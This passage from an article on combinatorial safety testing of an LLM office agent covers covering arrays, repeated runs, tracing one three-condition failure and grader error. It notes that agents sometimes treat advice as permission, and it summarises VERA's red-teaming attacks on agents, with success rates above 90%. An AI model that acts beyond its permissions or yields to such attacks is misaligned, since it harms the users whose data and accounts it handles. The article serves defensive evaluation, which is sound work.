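The list includes the source of the instruction because agents sometimes treat advice as permission. It includes data and permissions because a leak requires both private data and a way to send it. The company varies permissions by switching the tools themselves on and off. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used this design for a single task, transferring funds. It kept the prompts and policies the same and changed only the access to working tools.

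Long histories can make agents erratic, but *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one model behaved safely 59% of the time with no earlier interactions and 79% of the time after 20. The company therefore tests its agent both with no history and with a long one. It has less evidence that time pressure, conflicting rules and tool errors matter, but added them to the tests because staff had complained about them.

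Eight factors with three values each make 3⁸ = 6,561 situations, which contain 252 pairs of values and 1,512 triples. A small experiment can run every situation many times. For instance, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a study of groups of agents, had six combinations and ran each 25 times in its main discussion task. Running each of the 6,561 situations 25 times would take about 164,000 runs.

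### Choosing the array

The company can generate a covering array with a program such as ACTS or PICT (both listed by Qin and colleagues), or download one from NIST. According to Ulrike Grömping, NIST's library holds 21,964 arrays, but some are much larger than the smallest known, so the published sizes are worth checking first. For eight factors with three values each, *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists 13 tests for all pairs (the proven minimum), 42 for all triples and 141 for all four-way combinations.

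With about 420 runs to spend on the array, the company has three choices:

| Array | Tests | Runs of each test | Fewest runs for any triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| All triples | 42 | 10 | 10 |
| All four-way combinations | 141 | 3 | 9 |

The array of pairs includes at most 48% of the triples, no matter how many times the company runs it. The four-way array is a serious alternative because every triple occurs in at least three of its tests. Each test is run three times, so every triple gets at least nine runs. But the company would have to build and check 141 situations instead of 42, and three runs are too few to estimate how often any one situation fails. For these reasons, the company chooses the array of triples.

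Colbourn and colleagues built this array from 14 tests. They replaced every value with the next one in its list to get 14 more, then repeated the step for another 14. Each value therefore appears in exactly 14 tests, or 140 runs, so the company also gets plenty of evidence about individual values.

### Dividing the budget

| Purpose | Tests | Runs of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parts | 17 | 10 | 170 |
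| Array of all triples | 42 | 10 | 420 |
| Tracing and confirming failures | Depends on the results | Varies | 210 |
| Requests sampled from real use | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Search | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The tests of single parts consist of the ordinary situation and 16 versions of it, each with one value changed. Each test has ten runs, which have the same eight values but different names, documents and wording. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the mailbox, calendar and files.

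### Why each test needs several runs

If a combination causes a failure 30% of the time, a single run will miss it 70% of the time. Five runs will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten runs 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the failure occurs only 5% of the time, ten runs will all miss it 60% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Real agents vary this much. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, one agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

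Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's word choices least random.

One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A safety tester should report how often the agent succeeds every time, since one email to the wrong person can do harm even if the other four attempts go well. The agent's success rate also varied widely between tasks. If every task had the same 34.4% chance, the agent would have solved only about 0.5% of them five times in a row. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which here is the share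 of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs.

Ten runs per test also can't show that a new version of the agent is slightly better. According to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement on the same 500-task benchmark took about nine full runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement took about 36.

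### Separating failures from chance

In the 170 runs on single parts, the agent fails three times, each time on a different test. This suggests a background failure rate of about 2%. In the array, it fails 12 times in 420 runs. One test accounts for four of these failures, another for two, and six tests for one each.

Most of this could be chance. With a background failure rate of 2%, about eight of the 42 tests would fail at least once in ten runs, and there would be about a 50% chance that at least one test failed twice or more. If the company followed up only tests with three or more failures, it would have a 4% chance of any false alarm. But it would also have a 38% chance of missing a combination that fails 30% of the time.

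Before the first run, the company therefore decided to repeat every test that failed two or more times. If a test fails 30% of the time, this rule has a 15% chance of missing it. Choosing the rule in advance stops the company from picking whichever one makes the results look best.

Comparing combinations instead of tests creates many more false alarms. If the company flagged every triple whose failure rate had at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, it could expect about 76 false alarms among the 1,512 triples even if none made failure more likely.

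The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Wan and Wang compared two ways of choosing tests on four models, so they used the correction to replace 95% intervals with 98.75% ones. For one model, LLaVA, the estimated advantage was 11 points, but the wider interval ran from 0.1 to 22.6 points, so the advantage could have been almost nothing.

With 1,512 triples, the correction would require at least four failures in ten runs. A combination that fails 30% of the time would meet that standard only about a third of the time. Rerunning the suspicious tests is better, because chance failures seldom recur at the same rate. The company runs both tests another 20 times. The test that had failed twice passes every time, so the company treats it as a false alarm. The other test fails in seven of its 20 runs.

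### Finding the smallest failing combination

In the failing test, a colleague's email asks the agent to share a folder of internal data within ten minutes. The agent can send to anyone and has no history, two of the owner's rules conflict, and the contact search returns an incomplete list without a warning. These eight values form 255 combinations (2⁸ − 1), any of which could be the cause of the failure.

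Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, first list the combinations that occur in failing tests but not in passing ones. If the cause always produced a failure, any combination that also occurred in a passing test could be ruled out. For systems that fail only some of the time, they compare how often each combination occurs in failing and passing tests, and they warn that some differences will arise by chance.

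The array alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Every pair in the failing test also occurs in at least two other tests, none of which failed consistently, so a pair is unlikely to be the cause. A triple could be the cause, but on average, at least 16 of the 56 triples in each test occur in no other test.

The company therefore needs new runs. Cleve explains in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* that proving a circumstance caused a failure requires removing it and checking that the failure no longer occurs. The company resets one value at a time to its ordinary setting and runs each version ten times.

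| Value changed | Failures in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Share a folder → send a summary | 3 |
| Colleague's email → the owner | 0 |
| Internal data → public data | 4 |
| Send to anyone → draft only | 3 |
| Conflicting rules → no conflict | 4 |
| Due in ten minutes → no time pressure | 0 |
| Incomplete result → no tool error | 0 |

At a failure rate of 35%, a change with no effect would still give ten runs without a failure about 1% of the time, so the three results with no failures are unlikely to be luck. The company then puts only the colleague's email, the ten-minute deadline and the incomplete result into an otherwise ordinary situation, and the agent fails in six of 20 runs. These three values are enough to cause the failure, and removing any one of them prevents it. The smallest combination that causes a failure is sometimes called a *minimal failure-causing schema*, a term that *BayesFLo*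 (2024) credits to Nie and Leung.

The agent's logs contain a possible explanation. The incomplete list includes only one of several people called Maria. When the owner makes the request, the agent asks which Maria to include. When a colleague makes it and there is no deadline, the agent searches again. When a colleague makes it ten minutes before a deadline and the owner isn't in the conversation, the agent picks the only Maria on the list.

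Changing one value at a time is practical with eight values, but not with a long email thread with hundreds of details. *Delta debugging* removes groups of details at once and keeps each reduction that still fails. *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find the smallest part of a prompt that makes a language model refuse a harmless request. When results vary between runs, each reduction must be tested several times. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds statistical checks to handle this and tries them on a mobile robot and a lift-dispatching system. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

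### Confirming it on new cases

The company has studied one situation so closely that its explanation might not fit any others. To test this, someone who hasn't seen the failures writes 40 new cases that contain the three values, with the other five factors set at random. The agent attempts each case twice, once as written and once with a complete contact list. It fails 13 times with the incomplete list and once with the complete one, a difference of 30 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 15 to 45.

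The company also has to show that the agent handles the parts before it can call this a combination failure. In the array's 13 other tests with an incomplete result, the agent failed three of 130 runs, or 2.3%, and it failed no more often with either of the other two values. Even if those errors never coincided, the agent should succeed about 93% of the time on the three values together. It succeeded in 67.5% of the new cases, so the combination gap is about 26 points.

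The agent also fails on two of the 100 requests sampled from real use, which puts its failure rate in use between about 0.2% and 7%. None of those requests contained the dangerous combination. The company's records show all three values in 50 of 20,000 past requests. At the failure rate measured on the new cases, the agent would send something to the wrong person because of this combination about once every 1,200 requests.

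The search comes last and excludes the combination already found. It turns up two more failures, but the company has no runs left to check them.

### When the grader is wrong

A script can compare recipients with a list, but when two rules conflict, someone has to judge who should have received the message. If the company leaves this to a language model, even a fairly accurate grader can distort the results. Suppose the agent really fails in 12 of 420 runs, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly marks 5% of good runs as failures. It will mark about 31 runs as failures, about 20 of them wrongly.

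A person should therefore read every reported failure and a sample of the passes. Even if they read 60 passes and find no mistakes, the grader could have missed failures in up to 5% of all the passes, or about 20 runs in this array.

Wan and Wang checked 71 failures by hand and found that the grader should have accepted four of the answers. When they reran a set of passing tests, fewer than 1% failed.

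A grader can also give the same run different scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports three gradings of the same saved runs for each of two agents. The scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, compared with 1.21 and 0.70 when the agents repeated the tasks. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that some variation attributed to agents comes from the grader.

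### A published system at a larger scale

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, which automates much of this work. Language models read about 800 research papers and listed 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, such as email or payments. VERA combines one of each into a test, then writes a script that sets up the starting state and a program that checks for harm. After filtering, 1,600 cases remained. On average, attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker controlled only the user's messages, and in 93.9% when the attacker could also alter what the tools returned.

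VERA covers far more risks than the office suite, and it runs agents in isolated environments with working email, code hosting and payment services. But it covers combinations unevenly. Its 1,600 cases can include at most 17% of the 9,548 pairs of a risk and an attack method. The published results sort the risks and attack methods into broader groups, and every pair of these groups has a result.

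Some of those results may be noise. For example, social-engineering attacks in customer-management software succeeded 42.9% of the time, far below the 83.9% average for that environment. But 42.9% could mean three successes in seven runs. If every cell in that table had seven runs and the same true success rate of 84%, we would expect one or two of its 110 cells to be this low by chance. VERA reports no repeated runs or margins of error that would show whether the difference is real.

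VERA also can't show that harm required a combination. Each case has a harmless version, but that version measures whether the agent completes an ordinary task, not how often the agent causes harm when one element of the attack is missing.

The model that plays the attacker rephrases its request whenever the agent refuses. This makes VERA good at finding failures but harder to use for tracing their causes, because two runs of the same case may contain different requests. When the attacking model reports that it failed, VERA skips the checking program and records no harm, so it can miss harm that the attacker didn't detect.

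### Reporting the results

The company could publish this statement:

We tested version 3.1 of the agent with eight factors of three values each. Our array of 42 tests contained all 252 pairs and all 1,512 triples of these values. We ran each test ten times and followed up those that failed at least twice. If a triple appears in only one test, this rule has a 15% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 30% of runs, and a 91% chance of missing one that occurs in 5%. We confirmed one failure caused by a combination of three conditions: the email came from a colleague, it set a ten-minute deadline, and the contact search returned an incomplete list. Under these conditions, the agent addressed the wrong person in 13 of 40 new cases. Based on its results with each condition separately, we would expect about three. With a complete list, it failed in one of the 40. On 100 requests sampled from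 real use, the agent failed twice (95% interval: 0.2% to 7%). A search found two more failures that we have not confirmed. A person read every failure and 60 of the passes. We did not cover all combinations of four or more values, and we did not test several agents working together.

Anyone judging a claim that a developer tested combinations can ask:

1. Which factors and values did the testers list, and did they check the list against real incidents?
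2. What share of the pairs and triples did the tests include?
3. How many times did they run each test, and how often would a failure have to occur for them to notice it?
4. How did the system do on the parts alone, with the same request and the same scoring?
5. How many combinations did they compare, and did the failures recur in new cases?
6. How often does the grader miss a failure or report a false one?
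7. Have the model, tools or permissions changed since the test?
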